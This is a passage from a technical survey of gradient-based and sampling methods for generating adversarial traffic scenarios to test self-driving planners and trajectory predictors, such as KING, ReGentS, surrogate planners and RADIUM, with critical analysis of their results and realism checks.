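Each yes-or-no answer requires access to the predictor's full forecast and the car's true future, because the program calculates the answer by comparing them. An outsider watching a real car could see only whether it braked. The method does show that a search can work without the predictor's derivatives, which is useful to a developer whose software contains non-differentiable parts.

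### Paths that a real car can drive

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of whether these attacks are physically possible. They attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people drove in a driving simulator, with an oncoming ego vehicle. The predictor received 1.2 seconds of history and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The table shows the results when the search maximized average forecast error.

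| What the attack changes | Average forecast error (m) | Average acceleration in the altered history (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.51 |
| Past positions | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Past positions, with the limits of Zhang and colleagues | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Past controls | 1.030 | 1.66 |
| Past and future controls, both kept near the original path | 0.250 | 0.90 |

Changing the positions produced paths with average accelerations of about 5 g, which no car can drive. The limits from Zhang and colleagues hardly helped, because they come from the dataset, and this one includes several collisions with extreme accelerations. The sampling rate also matters. Moving one position by 20 cm creates impossible accelerations of up to 40 m/s² at ten positions per second, but an ordinary 1.6 m/s² at the two per second of nuScenes. This weakens the claim by Li and colleagues that staying close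 to the original path is enough to keep it realistic, though they check their final paths against a vehicle model.

The method in the last row addresses the problem with moving the car before the forecast begins. Schumann and colleagues give the example of a car that intends to turn left and an attack that tries to make the predictor forecast that it will go straight. If the altered history leaves the car going too fast to turn, it really will go straight, and the forecast is correct. They therefore optimize the future controls together with the past ones, so the car can still complete its original maneuver.

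They enforce this with a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d), where d is the distance from the original path in meters. The penalty grows to infinity as d approaches 0.9 m, and the program halves the step size whenever an update would cross that limit. AdvDO's closeness term sets no such limit. The remaining increase in error, from 0.115 m to 0.250 m, is small for cars that are meters apart, though a 1.2-second forecast leaves little time for errors to grow.

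Schumann and colleagues also propose an attack that hides a collision instead of faking one. It changes a car's future path so that the car hits the ego vehicle, while keeping the forecast the same. More than 70% of the resulting paths were on a collision course, and the histories differed from the originals by at most about 7 cm on average. But no predictor could tell from a nearly unchanged history that the driver was about to change course, so the result may reflect the limits of forecasting from past motion more than a flaw in Trajectron++. The test also had no planner, so it can't show whether the ego vehicle would have avoided the collision.

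### Learned adversaries for trajectory-conditioned planners

All the attacks above backpropagate through the predictor or query it. Several 2026 methods for testing trajectory-conditioned planners instead train or steer a model of the adversary, and they only need the planner to drive.

In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, a diffusion model generates the adversary's path by removing noise step by step, guided at each step by the gradient of an adversarial cost. The model receives the latest histories of all vehicles at every time step, so the adversary adapts to the ego vehicle. A controller with a bicycle model then turns the path into drivable commands.

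*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a generator that bases its attacks on the paths the planner has recently driven. One of its targets is PlanTF, a planner that reads the map and the surrounding vehicles. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains adversaries against the planner Plan-R1 and can use two vehicles together to close off the space the ego vehicle needs. That attack mainly reduces the ego vehicle's progress and time to collision, and hardly changes its compliance with traffic rules.

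Methods that train an adversary work with planners that have no usable derivatives, and the adversary can react during the drive. But they have to train the adversary first, while a gradient search can start from any scenario as long as the planner's weights are available.

### A surrogate for planners that read camera images

An end-to-end planner takes camera images and returns a path for the ego vehicle. Gradient attacks on such networks are common, but most of them change the image. *Off the Rails* (2026) uses projected gradient descent to alter the pixels of the camera images, or to design a printed patch for a surface that the cameras will see. The gradient runs from the planned path back to the pixels. An attack that changes how a car moves must also backpropagate through the renderer, because the car's movement changes the pixels.

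Seyam and colleagues avoid the renderer by replacing the part of the planner that reads images. An end-to-end planner consists roughly of a perception module, which turns images into internal features c, and a planning head, which turns the features into a path τ. Their surrogate is

π̂(b) = f_head(A(b))

Here, f_head is a copy of the planner's planning head with frozen weights. The input b is a BEV state, which lists the true positions and recent motion of the surrounding vehicles, the lanes, the ego vehicle's state and the navigation command. The adapter A is a network that converts this list into the features the head expects. It has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 86.2 million for the planner SparseDrive and 92.1 million for DiffusionDrive.

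To train the adapter, Seyam and colleagues ran each planner on nuScenes images and recorded its features and planned paths. They then minimized

‖A(b) − c‖² + 0.1 ‖π̂(b) − τ‖²

The first part makes the adapter's features match those from the real images. The second part makes the resulting path match the real planner's path, which matters because some small errors in the features may affect the head's output much more than others.

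DiffusionDrive needs one more change. Its head proposes several candidate paths, scores them and drives the best one. This choice jumps between candidates, so Seyam and colleagues soften it, though they don't give the formula. The usual softmax mixture can produce a path that matches none of the candidates. If one candidate stops after 10 m with weight 0.6 and another continues for 30 m with weight 0.4, the real planner stops at 10 m but the softened one travels 18 m. Sharper weights would bring the softened planner closer to the real one but leave less gradient to guide the search from one candidate to the other.

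During the attack, the bicycle model turns the adversary's controls u into a path s, which replaces the car's recorded path in b, and the surrogate predicts how the ego vehicle will respond. With J as the collision cost, the gradient is

dJ/du = (∂J/∂s + ∂J/∂π̂ · ∂π̂/∂b · ∂b/∂s) · ds/du

The first term in the brackets is the direct path and the second is the indirect path through the planning head. The second term lets the search exploit how this particular planner responds, for example by finding a cut-in to which it reacts too late. The surrogate predicts at several moments along the adversary's path, so the predicted reaction changes as the adversary moves.

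A surrogate that is given the true positions of all vehicles can't reproduce a planner's failures to detect them. Seyam and colleagues defend using such a surrogate by analyzing the planners' crashes in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with realistic images. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before 95.9% of its crashes, and SparseDrive before 95.8%. The result depends little on the definition of detection, since DiffusionDrive's share stayed between 89.3% and 97.8% with stricter and looser thresholds. However, a planner can detect a car and still misjudge its speed, and the surrogate would miss crashes caused by that error.

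### What the surrogate costs

The search for 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering those scenes for retraining took another 70. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would take about 4,300 GPU-hours, with roughly 60 candidates per scene and one rendered clip per candidate.

The advantage is, if anything, larger than estimated. The surrogate search runs up to 60 optimizations per scene with 40 gradient steps each, producing up to 2,400 versions of the adversary's path. At 1.4 GPU-hours per clip, rendering all of them for 50 scenes would take up to 168,000 GPU-hours. These figures all assume the same video generator, and a renderer that needed less compute would narrow the gap.

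*Challenger* (2025), another method that produces adversarial driving videos, faced the same problem. Rendering every candidate path and testing it on a driving model would have taken too much compute, so the method scores the paths with a simple function, without a planner. This also takes little compute, but the resulting scenes aren't aimed at any particular planner's weaknesses.

### How closely the surrogate matches the planner

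Seyam and colleagues compared each surrogate with its planner on 5,119 nuScenes samples that neither the planner nor the adapter had trained on. A collision here means the planned path hits something within three seconds.

| Measure | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between the planner's path and the human driver's (m) | 0.609 | 0.575 |
| Distance between the surrogate's path and the planner's (m) | 0.620 | 0.643 |
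| Samples in which the planner collides | 1.60% | 1.33% |
| Samples in which the surrogate collides | 1.52% | 1.07% |
| Precision: share of the surrogate's collisions that the planner shares | 0.603 | 0.673 |
| Recall: share of the planner's collisions that the surrogate finds | 0.573 | 0.544 |

Seyam and colleagues regard the distances as a good result because the surrogate is about as far from the planner as the planner is from the human driver. This is a weak test, because a surrogate that ignored the planner and returned the human driver's path would do slightly better. Its distance from the planner would be the human driver's, 0.609 m or 0.575 m.

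The collision figures are more convincing. If the surrogate's collisions were unrelated to the planner's, its precision would be the base rate of about 1.5%. Its precision is 38 times the base rate for SparseDrive and 51 times for DiffusionDrive. But there were few collisions. DiffusionDrive collided in about 68 samples, and its surrogate predicted about 37 of them, so the recall of 0.544 has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points.

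These samples also come from ordinary driving, while a search deliberately looks for unusual situations in which the surrogate fails. Some of those failures will be errors of the surrogate, so the best check is to show the real planner the rendered attacks. In this check, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26, though the search had selected the scenes for how close the attacker came, not for a confirmed collision.

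Seyam and colleagues also checked that the gradients through the surrogate are finite and similar in size across scenes. This rules out exploding gradients but doesn't show that the gradients point in the right direction for the real planner. Testing their direction would require nudging a control, rendering the scene again and measuring how the planner's path changes, which would be feasible for a few scenes.

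### Who can use these attacks

Building the surrogate requires the planner's weights, its internal features and the ability to backpropagate through its head, all of which a company has when testing its own planner. AdvDO's assumptions also suit a developer. Its attacker has the predictor's weights and the recorded future of every car. Nobody has that future on a real road, but any simulation of a recorded scene provides it. Cao and colleagues justify these assumptions as a worst case that defenders should prepare for.

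Someone trying to cause a crash on a real road would also have to drive the optimized path precisely enough, which *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, calls the key challenge in using a real vehicle. Some of the attacks depend on shifts of a few centimeters. In a simulator, the adversarial agent follows its controls exactly.

For a developer, the surrogate's main weakness is that it misses nearly half of the planner's collisions in ordinary driving, and it may miss a larger or smaller share of attacks. Crashes that also occur with the real planner therefore give only a lower bound on its weaknesses, and a search that finds none doesn't show that the planner is safe. The surrogate's unconfirmed collisions don't give a lower bound, because a third or more of them may be false alarms.

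## Local optima and ways out of them

Gradient descent stalls at a local optimum, where no small change to the controls lowers the cost, even if the vehicles have not collided. KING's search found no valid collision in 17.5% of its attacks in CARLA. When Yin and colleagues ran the same method on recorded traffic, it failed in 51%. In individual runs, they found a few recurring patterns of failure, some caused by the cost function and others by the geometry of a turning car. Their own method, ReGentS, adds rules against the worst of them.

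### Fixation on one agent

KING's attraction term acts only on the agent with the lowest average distance to the ego vehicle. Each update brings that agent closer, so the agent selected in the first iteration tends to stay selected. Yin and colleagues call this the minimum trap.

The average distance can also favor a parked car from the start. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 5 m/s for eight seconds and passes a parked car that was 20 m ahead. An oncoming car, also at 5 m/s, starts 80 m ahead and reaches the ego vehicle at the end. If we ignore the sideways gaps and measure once per second, the parked car is 11 m away on average and the oncoming car 40 m. The search will try to move the parked car, although the oncoming car needs only a slight change of direction to cause a head-on collision.

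In one scene of recorded traffic, KING's method similarly fixed on a stopped vehicle while another agent turning at the junction could have caused an avoidable collision. A stopped car is hard to use as an attacker because the search can't steer it until it moves.

Averaging the cost over time causes problems even when the selected agent is a good choice. For the right-turning agent that the average pulled back toward the ego vehicle, Yin and colleagues suggest changing only its path before the junction. The cost function does nearly the opposite, because most of the gradient for the early steering commands comes from the late steps, when the two cars have already moved apart.

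### Why cars ahead swerve and cars behind follow

An agent ahead of the ego vehicle can cause a rear-end collision by braking, but Yin and colleagues found that such agents often steered away from the ego vehicle instead, and sometimes swung from side to side. The cause is the gradient of the distance between the two vehicles with respect to the agent's heading.

Place the origin at the ego vehicle's next position, with x pointing forward and y to the left. The agent is 20 m ahead and 1 m to the left, and it moves 2.5 m in the next step, as a car does at 10 m/s in a quarter of a second. If its heading is ψ, counted positive to the left, it arrives at (20 + 2.5 cos ψ, 1 + 2.5 sin ψ). The squared distance between the cars is then

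D² = 407.25 + 100 cos ψ + 5 sin ψ

and its slope is

dD²/dψ = 5 (cos ψ − 20 sin ψ) m² per radian.

| Agent's heading | Slope (m² per radian) | What gradient descent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight ahead | +5.00 | Turns the agent right, toward the ego vehicle's line |
| 1° left | +3.25 | Turns it right |
| 2.9° left | 0 | Nothing |
| 5° left | −3.73 | Turns it further left |
| 10° left | −12.44 | Turns it further left, more strongly |

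The sign flips where tan ψ = 1/20, when the agent's heading equals its bearing, the direction from the ego vehicle to the agent. At this heading the agent drives straight away from the ego vehicle, so the distance is at its maximum and a turn to either side reduces it. Once the heading exceeds the bearing, turning further away reduces the distance, and the slope gets steeper as the agent turns. The distance is smallest when the agent has turned around completely and drives back toward the ego vehicle. KING instead minimizes the gap between bounding boxes. If the two points are the centers of cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the slope of that gap changes sign even earlier, at a heading of about 0.3 degrees.

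For an agent at distance R and bearing β that moves a distance ℓ in the step, the slope is

dD²/dψ = 2Rℓ sin(β − ψ).

This also explains why an agent behind the ego vehicle, at a bearing close to 180 degrees, falls in line and is unlikely to overtake. The slope is zero when the agent points straight at the ego vehicle, but here that heading is a minimum, so the search keeps returning the agent to it. As a result, the only likely crash is a rear-end collision.

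Small errors in the data can start a swerve. An agent in the ego vehicle's lane, 20 m ahead and 10 cm off its center line, has a bearing of only 0.3 degrees. Recorded headings are noisy, as Yin and colleagues point out, so two cars driving in the same direction are never perfectly aligned.

Braking would work much better in this example. At a heading of 5 degrees, turning the agent one more degree lowers the squared distance by 0.08 m², while shortening its step by 10 cm lowers it by 4.5 m². Plain gradient descent would put most of the change into braking if it scaled both controls sensibly. Adam produces updates of about the same size for both controls, even though the steering slope is much weaker. This probably makes the swerves more common, although Yin and colleagues didn't test other optimizers.

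A single step doesn't explain why the cars swing back, because a steering command rotates the whole path after it and its full slope sums the effects on every later step. Suppose the agent holds its 5-degree heading and the ego vehicle holds its speed. If a command has six or fewer steps left in the rollout, the sum is negative and the search turns the agent further left. With seven or more steps left, the sum is positive. By then the ego vehicle has nearly reached the place where the agent turned, and a right turn brings the paths together. The search can therefore correct the early and late parts of one drive in opposite directions, which would produce an S-shaped path.

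In one scene, unnecessary turns made the agent hit another background car, though it could have caused the intended crash just by slowing down. Yin and colleagues warn that the problem may also affect diffusion models that generate vehicle controls, because the same gradient often guides them toward collisions.

### What ReGentS changes

ReGentS keeps KING's cost function and adds two rules. One cancels the steering update for an agent that would swerve, so the agent keeps its previous steering but can still brake. The rule covers only agents ahead of the ego vehicle whose heading and bearing are both within 22.5 degrees of the ego vehicle's direction. It applies when, for more than a set share of the time steps, the agent's heading is turned to the same side as its position and by a larger angle than its bearing.

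The other rule narrows the list of possible attackers before the search begins. It excludes all static agents and any agent that spends most of the original scenario in a 45-degree sector behind the ego vehicle.

The rules make the attackers' behavior more sensible. In one scene, KING's method drove an agent into another background car, while ReGentS slowed the agent down steadily in front of the ego vehicle. In another, KING's method chose a car behind the ego vehicle and produced a rear-end collision, while ReGentS chose a car that merged into the ego vehicle's path. In the scene with the stopped vehicle, ReGentS caused a head-on collision with an oncoming car.

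But the rules also exclude some common hazards, such as a parked car that pulls out without looking or a car that comes from behind, overtakes and cuts in. They don't change the average over time either, so an agent turning off at a junction can still be pulled back.

Yin and colleagues compared the two methods on 200 scenarios, each with up to 32 road users, from the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded city traffic. The planner was AIM-BEV, retrained for this data. KING's own experiments had at most four adversarial agents.

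| Measure | Original scenarios | KING's method | ReGentS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | – | 48.99% | 60.40% |
| Collision rate over all 200 scenarios | 25.50% | 59.00% | 69.50% |
| Average share of the route completed | 88.05% | 73.68% | 71.06% |
| Driving score (route completion reduced by penalties) | 74.20 | 56.19 | 50.78 |

The planner already crashed in 51 of the 200 unmodified scenarios (25.5%), so the attack success rate covers only the other 149. KING's method succeeded in 73 of these and ReGentS in 90. The difference of 17 is about twice as large as a typical chance fluctuation, so ReGentS's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

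The planner crashes in a quarter of ordinary recorded scenes. Some of those crashes may not be its fault, because the other cars repeat their recorded controls and don't react if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did. Even so, it is hard to say how either method would do against a competent planner.

KING's method had reached about 80% in CARLA. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to 49% to the difficulty of real traffic, and the fixation on parked cars and the swerves fit that explanation. But the settings also changed. Yin and colleagues ran Adam for up to 500 iterations with a step size of 0.001, so no control could change by more than about 0.5 in total. If the accelerations were in m/s², this would allow only gentle braking, while a curvature change of 0.5 per meter is more than any car can steer. The search would then find swerves much more easily than braking.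 If the controls were fractions of Waymax's limits, both could change substantially. A test with different step sizes for steering and acceleration would show how much of the problem comes from scaling.

### Would a better optimizer help?

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the cost. Newton's method also uses the curvature, or how the slope changes, to estimate where the slope will reach zero, and then jumps there. Hanselmann and colleagues tried Newton's method because KING's search space is small by the standards of deep learning.

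The curvature takes too long to compute. With four agents there are 640 controls, so the curvature is a 640 by 640 matrix. An iteration took 81 seconds with one agent, 157 with two and 317 with four, compared with about two seconds for Adam. The four-agent search therefore couldn't finish a single step within the limit of 180 seconds per route. The iterations that used curvature took roughly half a second per control, about the time of one backward pass, which suggests that the software computes the matrix one row at a time.

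Plain Newton steps would also have gone the wrong way in the swerve example. At 5 degrees left, the slope is −3.73 and the curvature is about −100, so a Newton step changes the heading by −0.037 radians, or 2.1 degrees to the right. The new heading, 2.9 degrees left, takes the agent as far as possible from the ego vehicle. This happens because Newton's method solves for a point of zero slope, which can be a maximum or a minimum. Practical versions include safeguards against this.

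L-BFGS is an alternative that uses less compute by estimating the curvature from recent gradients. Hanselmann and colleagues tested it with four agents on the same 80 routes.

| Optimizer | Attack success rate | Seconds per iteration | Seconds until half the scenarios had a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 78.75% | 2.03 | 6.40 |
| L-BFGS | 65.00% | 9.31 | 16.79 |

Each L-BFGS iteration runs the whole simulation up to five times, so only about 19 iterations fit into the time limit, compared with 89 for Adam. The total number of simulations was similar, but L-BFGS found 11 fewer collisions. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to its running time and its susceptibility to local minima. L-BFGS is designed to converge quickly to the nearest minimum, which doesn't help if no collision happens there. Adam's updates stay nearly full size even where the slope is small, and its running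 average of past gradients can carry the controls across a small rise in the cost.

Tuning Adam changes which collision it finds, but each run still finds only one. Yin and colleagues note that the variety of attacks depends entirely on the optimizer and its settings. The other way to deal with local optima is to keep many solutions at once.

### Restarts and a grid of attacks

The simplest remedy is to run the search several times from different starting controls. If a single run finds a collision with probability 0.4, and the runs are independent, five runs find at least one 92% of the time. In practice they aren't independent, because similar starts often lead to the same local optimum. Small random changes to the starting controls usually wouldn't escape KING's minimum trap, because the same agent would stay closest. Running one search per candidate agent would be more effective, but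 a recorded scene may contain up to 31 of them.

Restarts also use computing time that could go to longer runs. KING found collisions in half of the four-agent scenarios within about three iterations, so many short runs would suit the easy scenarios, but the hard ones need longer runs.

Seyam and colleagues found that a single optimized attack tends to rediscover the same failure. They therefore organize their runs with MAP-Elites, an algorithm for finding many good solutions that differ from each other. They run up to 60 optimizations per scene against their surrogate, stopping early if 15 in a row bring no improvement.

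MAP-Elites divides the possible solutions into a grid by their characteristics and keeps only the best one in each cell. Seyam and colleagues use two characteristics, the time gap at contact and the angle of approach, with five ranges each, which gives 25 cells. Each cell keeps the attack that comes physically closest to the ego vehicle. Suppose the search has found a cut-in that passes within 0.3 m, and then finds an attack from a side road that passes within 0.8 m. An ordinary search would discard the new attack, but MAP-Elites keeps both because they fall into different cells. In the standard version, the algorithm creates new candidates by randomly changing stored ones, so a mediocre side-road attack can develop into a good one even if no gradient leads there from the cut-in.

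Of the grid's two characteristics, the angle of approach does not conflict with the cost, but the time gap may. The cost has a term that pushes the two cars to reach the meeting point at the same time. If the time gap is the difference between their arrival times, the gradient pulls every attack toward a gap of zero, and cells for other gaps fill only when the descent fails to reach zero.

At the end, the method keeps only one attack from each scene's grid, the one with the smallest distance. This discards most of the variety within a scene, and the grid mainly helps the search avoid local optima. Any variety in the final set of 50 attacks comes from differences between scenes.

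Seyam and colleagues used a fixed rule to sort the attacks into six types, based on the attacker's position and heading relative to the ego vehicle during the approach and at first contact. Nobody had specified these types in advance. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on threats, while those on SparseDrive were spread over cut-ins, head-on threats and sudden braking in front. The researchers interpret the narrow spread as a weakness of DiffusionDrive, since the same search found a wider one for SparseDrive. This is reasonable, though the two surrogates may also make different attacks easy to find. The experiments don't include a version with plain restarts and no grid, so it is unclear how much of the variety is due to MAP-Elites.

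### Sampling failures instead of minimizing a cost

Another approach is to draw random scenarios from a probability distribution in which failures are common, instead of moving to the nearest minimum. Dawson and Fan (2023) developed this method for robots and other automated systems in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*. They argue that gradient descent typically finds only one failure, which may be a poor local optimum. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) extended the method to systems that steer by camera images in *RADIUM*.

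Let φ be the uncertain part of the environment, such as the actions of the other cars. In this method, J(φ) measures how badly the drive went, so a higher value is worse for the planner, the opposite of KING's cost. A drive counts as a failure if J reaches a threshold J*. RADIUM samples from

p(φ) ∝ p₀(φ) · exp(−τ [J* − J(φ)]₊)

where p₀(φ) is the probability of φ in normal operation and [z]₊ is a smoothed version of max(z, 0). At τ = 1, a scenario that falls short of the threshold by 1 gets 37% of the weight of an equally likely one at the threshold, and one that falls short by 3 gets 5%. The factor p₀ makes likely failures more common in the sample than bizarre ones.

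The number τ is the tempering parameter. At τ = 0, the program samples ordinary scenarios, and as τ rises toward 1, it concentrates on failures. If it started at τ = 1, each sample would move to the nearest group of failures and might never leave, because the scenarios between groups have little weight. With a low τ at first, the samples can spread out before the groups separate. In round i of N, RADIUM sets

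τ = 1 − exp(−5i/N),

so τ is 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds, 0.63 after a fifth and 0.92 after half. Most of the free exploration happens early.

To move a sample, the program uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). It proposes

φ′ = φ + ε ∇log p(φ) + η

where ε is the step size and η is random noise with variance 2ε. The gradient pulls the sample toward failures, while the noise lets it leave a local optimum. With ε = 0.01, a value used on one of the tasks, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 per parameter, the same size as the gradient's contribution for a slope of 14.

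MALA then compares the probability of φ′ with that of φ, correcting for the fact that a move in one direction may be more likely to be proposed than the move back. If the corrected ratio is at least 1, MALA accepts the proposal. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio. A proposal a third as probable as φ is therefore accepted about a third of the time, whereas gradient descent is not designed to make such moves. The same test rejects most of the huge jumps that an exploding gradient would cause.

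RADIUM applies these moves in a loop that also repairs the controller:

1. Draw 5 or 10 candidate failures from p₀, along with a set of candidate controllers.
2. Raise τ.
3. Sample new controllers that do well against the current failures and remain close to the original.
4. Move each candidate failure by a fixed number of MALA steps against the new controllers.
5. Return to step 2 until the rounds are complete.

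In the last rounds, the gradient version removes the noise and uses ordinary gradient descent to sharpen the results. Dawson and Fan call this quenching and found that it noticeably improved the final cost without making the failures less varied. A developer who only wants to test a fixed planner can skip step 3.

Dawson and Fan also prove a bound on the number of MALA steps needed for an accurate sample, and the bound grows only as about the square of the number of parameters. The proof requires that p₀ fall off steeply enough at the edges to outweigh the bumps in J. The bound contains the factor exp(40LR²), where L is an upper limit on how fast the slope of J can change and R is the radius of the region where the bumps may dominate. If LR² is 1, that factor is about 10¹⁷. The theorem therefore explains why gradients can help in high dimensions, but a developer can't use it to decide how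 long to run the sampler.

### What RADIUM's experiments show about driving

Most of the evidence comes from other fields. In 2023, Dawson and Fan experimented with drone formations, robots searching for hidden targets, a power grid, an F-16's ground collision avoidance system and a robot arm, and their results show the danger of relying on a single local search. They repaired each system against the failures found by gradient descent, then tested it on 100,000 random cases. In the formation and power-grid tasks, the gradient descent results suggested that the repair had fixed every failure, but the random cases still included a long tail of them. The failures found by sampling accurately predicted the worst cases.

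*RADIUM* adds two driving tasks. In one, the ego vehicle has to overtake two cars on a highway, and in the other it crosses an uncontrolled intersection with cross traffic. A neural network controls the vehicle using its speed and the color and depth images from a front camera. The uncertain parameters are the other vehicles' actions, 20 numbers on the highway and 30 at the intersection, far fewer than KING's 640. CARLA isn't differentiable, so Dawson and colleagues wrote a simple differentiable simulator and renderer.

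The RADIUM paper compares its method with and without gradients. The gradient-free version sets the gradient in MALA to zero, so it takes random steps with the same acceptance test. The paper also compares RADIUM with alternating gradient descent on the failures and the controller, and with L2C, a black-box search. All methods ran the same number of simulations. The paper measures the repaired controller's failure rate in 1,000 random scenarios, so its results can't be compared with KING's attack success rate.

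On the tasks without cameras, methods that used gradients produced safer controllers than methods that didn't, and a version of RADIUM did best in each group. On the camera tasks, which include driving, gradient descent did no better than L2C. Dawson and colleagues suspect that the renderer's gradients were poor, because these gradients can vary widely where one object hides another. Both versions of RADIUM still reached low failure rates on the camera tasks, and the version with gradients did better on some of them. Dawson and colleagues credit RADIUM's acceptance test, which rejects large steps caused by bad gradients.

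The comparison counts simulations instead of time, which favors the gradient version. Backpropagation made each simulated drive take about 2.5 times as long on the highway (1.72 seconds instead of 0.70) and 3 times as long at the intersection (6.65 seconds instead of 2.22). Across all tasks, the gradient version needed at best about half as many iterations as the gradient-free version, so it may not save any time on the driving tasks.

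Much of the extra time probably goes into differentiating the renderer. KING's direct path skips the renderer and takes only about 40% more time per iteration than random search. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that this is enough for finding failures, though it can't repair a controller that uses camera images. A sampler that used the direct gradient could leave a local optimum without spending time differentiating the renderer. However, it would need a realistic p₀ for hundreds of steering and acceleration values, which a developer would have to learn from recorded traffic.

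The last test ran the highway task on a physical one-tenth-scale car. The failures found in simulation also caused crashes on the track. In 1,000 simulated scenarios, repair lowered the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6%. In 20 trials on the track, it fell from 25% (five crashes) to 5% (one crash), a difference that could be chance. Dawson and colleagues say the sampler's noise also keeps it out of narrow minima, such as failures that exist only because of a quirk in the simulator. Such a sampler would have trouble staying at a collision that disappears when an agent's steering changes slightly, while gradient descent can converge to it.

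## Checking that scenarios are realistic and avoidable

A search may find a crash that happens only in one simulator, or one that involves a car behaving like no real driver. Before using the scenario, a developer needs to check whether a real car could follow the attacker's path, whether a driver would, whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash, and whether the crash recurs in a more detailed simulator. A scenario can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, any car can drift into the oncoming lane, but few drivers do it for no reason. Drivers do run red lights, but the ego vehicle may be unable to avoid the collision when it happens.

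### Can a car drive this path?

Optimizing controls instead of positions answers part of this question in advance. The bicycle model rules out sideways motion, and limits on the controls keep steering and acceleration within a car's range. However, the model leaves out tire grip, which braking and turning share. A simple check is

√(a² + (v²κ)²) ≤ μg

where a is the acceleration, v the speed, κ the path's curvature, g the acceleration of gravity and μ the friction coefficient, about 0.9 on dry asphalt. The limit is then about 8.8 m/s². A car that brakes at 6 m/s² while turning at 7 m/s² needs 9.2 m/s² and would slide, although each value is fine on its own.

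This check matters most for agents that the search has sped up. KING's starting traffic drives at about 4 m/s, where even a turn with a 5 m radius needs only 3.2 m/s² of grip, but at 8 m/s the same turn needs 12.8 m/s².

Coarse time steps cause a different error. The simple bicycle equations move the car along its old heading for a whole step, so its position lags behind in a turn. After a 90-degree turn at constant speed, the simulated car is about vΔt/√2 from where it should be. At 5 m/s, that is 0.88 m with KING's quarter-second steps and 0.18 m with CARLA's 20 steps per second. Fitting the model to CARLA's motion may hide some of this error. Rerunning the optimized controls with a much smaller step would show whether the crash depends on this error.

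Recorded traffic used to start the search may itself fail the physical checks. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, applied the same tests to generated scenes and to real ones from nuPlan, a driving dataset with its own closed-loop simulator. Their generator, Nexus-Ω, builds on Nexus, a diffusion model of traffic. Each time the model removes some noise, Nexus-Ω adjusts its estimate of the final scene to satisfy constraints such as staying on the road, while keeping it close to the original estimate.

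| Share of nuPlan scenes | Real recordings | Nexus | Nexus-Ω |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a collision | 13.62% | 43.12% | 17.36% |
| With a vehicle off the road | 0.00% | 40.13% | 10.39% |
| With physically possible motion throughout | 81.22% | 88.63% | 91.91% |
| Passing all three tests | 71.67% | 32.35% | 72.27% |

Collisions occur in fewer than one in seven scenes of real traffic, so most of these failures are probably errors in the recorded positions and sizes of vehicles. A single bad track fails the whole scene, so only 81.22% of recorded scenes passed the test for physically possible motion, although 97.40% of vehicles did.

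Nexus-Ω matches the recordings on the combined test, but its vehicles move more smoothly and more of them are off the road. A single validity percentage does not show such differences, and it is hard to interpret without running the same tests on real data.

### Would a driver do it?

KING's cost has no lane-keeping term, so agents that never meet the ego vehicle sometimes drift into the opposing lane or change lanes for no reason. Hanselmann and colleagues accept this as a consequence of placing few constraints on the search, and argue that the scenarios are still useful for training.

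Much of this behavior could probably be removed after the search. A developer could restore the original controls of every agent except the attacker and rerun the scenario. If the ego vehicle still crashes, the other changes were unnecessary.

Other KING crashes need only a small, common deviation by an agent. In one, an agent is slightly off its lane center, and AIM-BEV turns too wide and hits it. CARLA's background cars usually stay close to their lane centers, so such poor lane keeping rarely causes a crash in ordinary simulated traffic.

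The optimized agents also don't react during a rollout. The rule-based driver that controls the starting traffic would brake for a predicted collision, but the search replaces it with a fixed list of commands. The agent follows this list whatever the ego vehicle does, even if a crash is plainly coming.

People usually react before a crash. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, extracted the paths of 385 road users from surveillance videos of 144 crashes and labeled what each one did. They used the braking label 163 times, the swerving label 111 times and the no-maneuver label 123 times. Reactions are probably less common in crashes generally, because they chose videos that highlight subtle or reactive behavior. Still, a car that continues into a collision its driver could see coming needs an explanation, such as distraction.

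One possible test is to switch control of the attacker back to a reactive driver model for the last second or two before contact. If the crash no longer happens, it depended on the attacker not reacting. The developer may want to keep some of these scenarios, since some real drivers are inattentive, but should count them separately.

#### What learned traffic models add

A traffic model trained on recordings tends to produce typical motion and can react during the drive, as the adversary in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* does. The researchers tested two planners on 25 nuPlan scenes in which the adversary cuts in and brakes. The rate of at-fault collisions by the ego vehicle rose from 4% without an adversary to 23% for one planner and 26% for the other. The researchers selected the scenes by hand and say they can't rule out unintentional bias.

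They also report a "realism deviation" of 0.36 to 0.38, similar to that of an earlier diffusion method. It measures how far the adversary's speed, acceleration and jerk are from those of ordinary driving, but not whether the driver has a reason to move that way. A driver who cuts in and then brakes with an empty road ahead may never exceed an ordinary acceleration.

To capture more of the behavior, RCG trains a network to place similar driving behavior close together and to separate safe from unsafe behavior, then refines the network with the crash videos. To create an attack, a trajectory predictor proposes 32 paths for the adversary. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's previous paths and chooses the one most similar to known unsafe driving.

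Stoler and colleagues used this choice in two existing methods, CAT and SEAL, which also select an adversary's path from a predictor's proposals. The attacks led to more near misses and more collisions that the ego vehicle initiated, and fewer of the impacts were T-bone crashes. The ego vehicle completed more of the scenarios, with the rate for SEAL rising from 33.2% to 39.1%, so the more plausible attacks were weaker.

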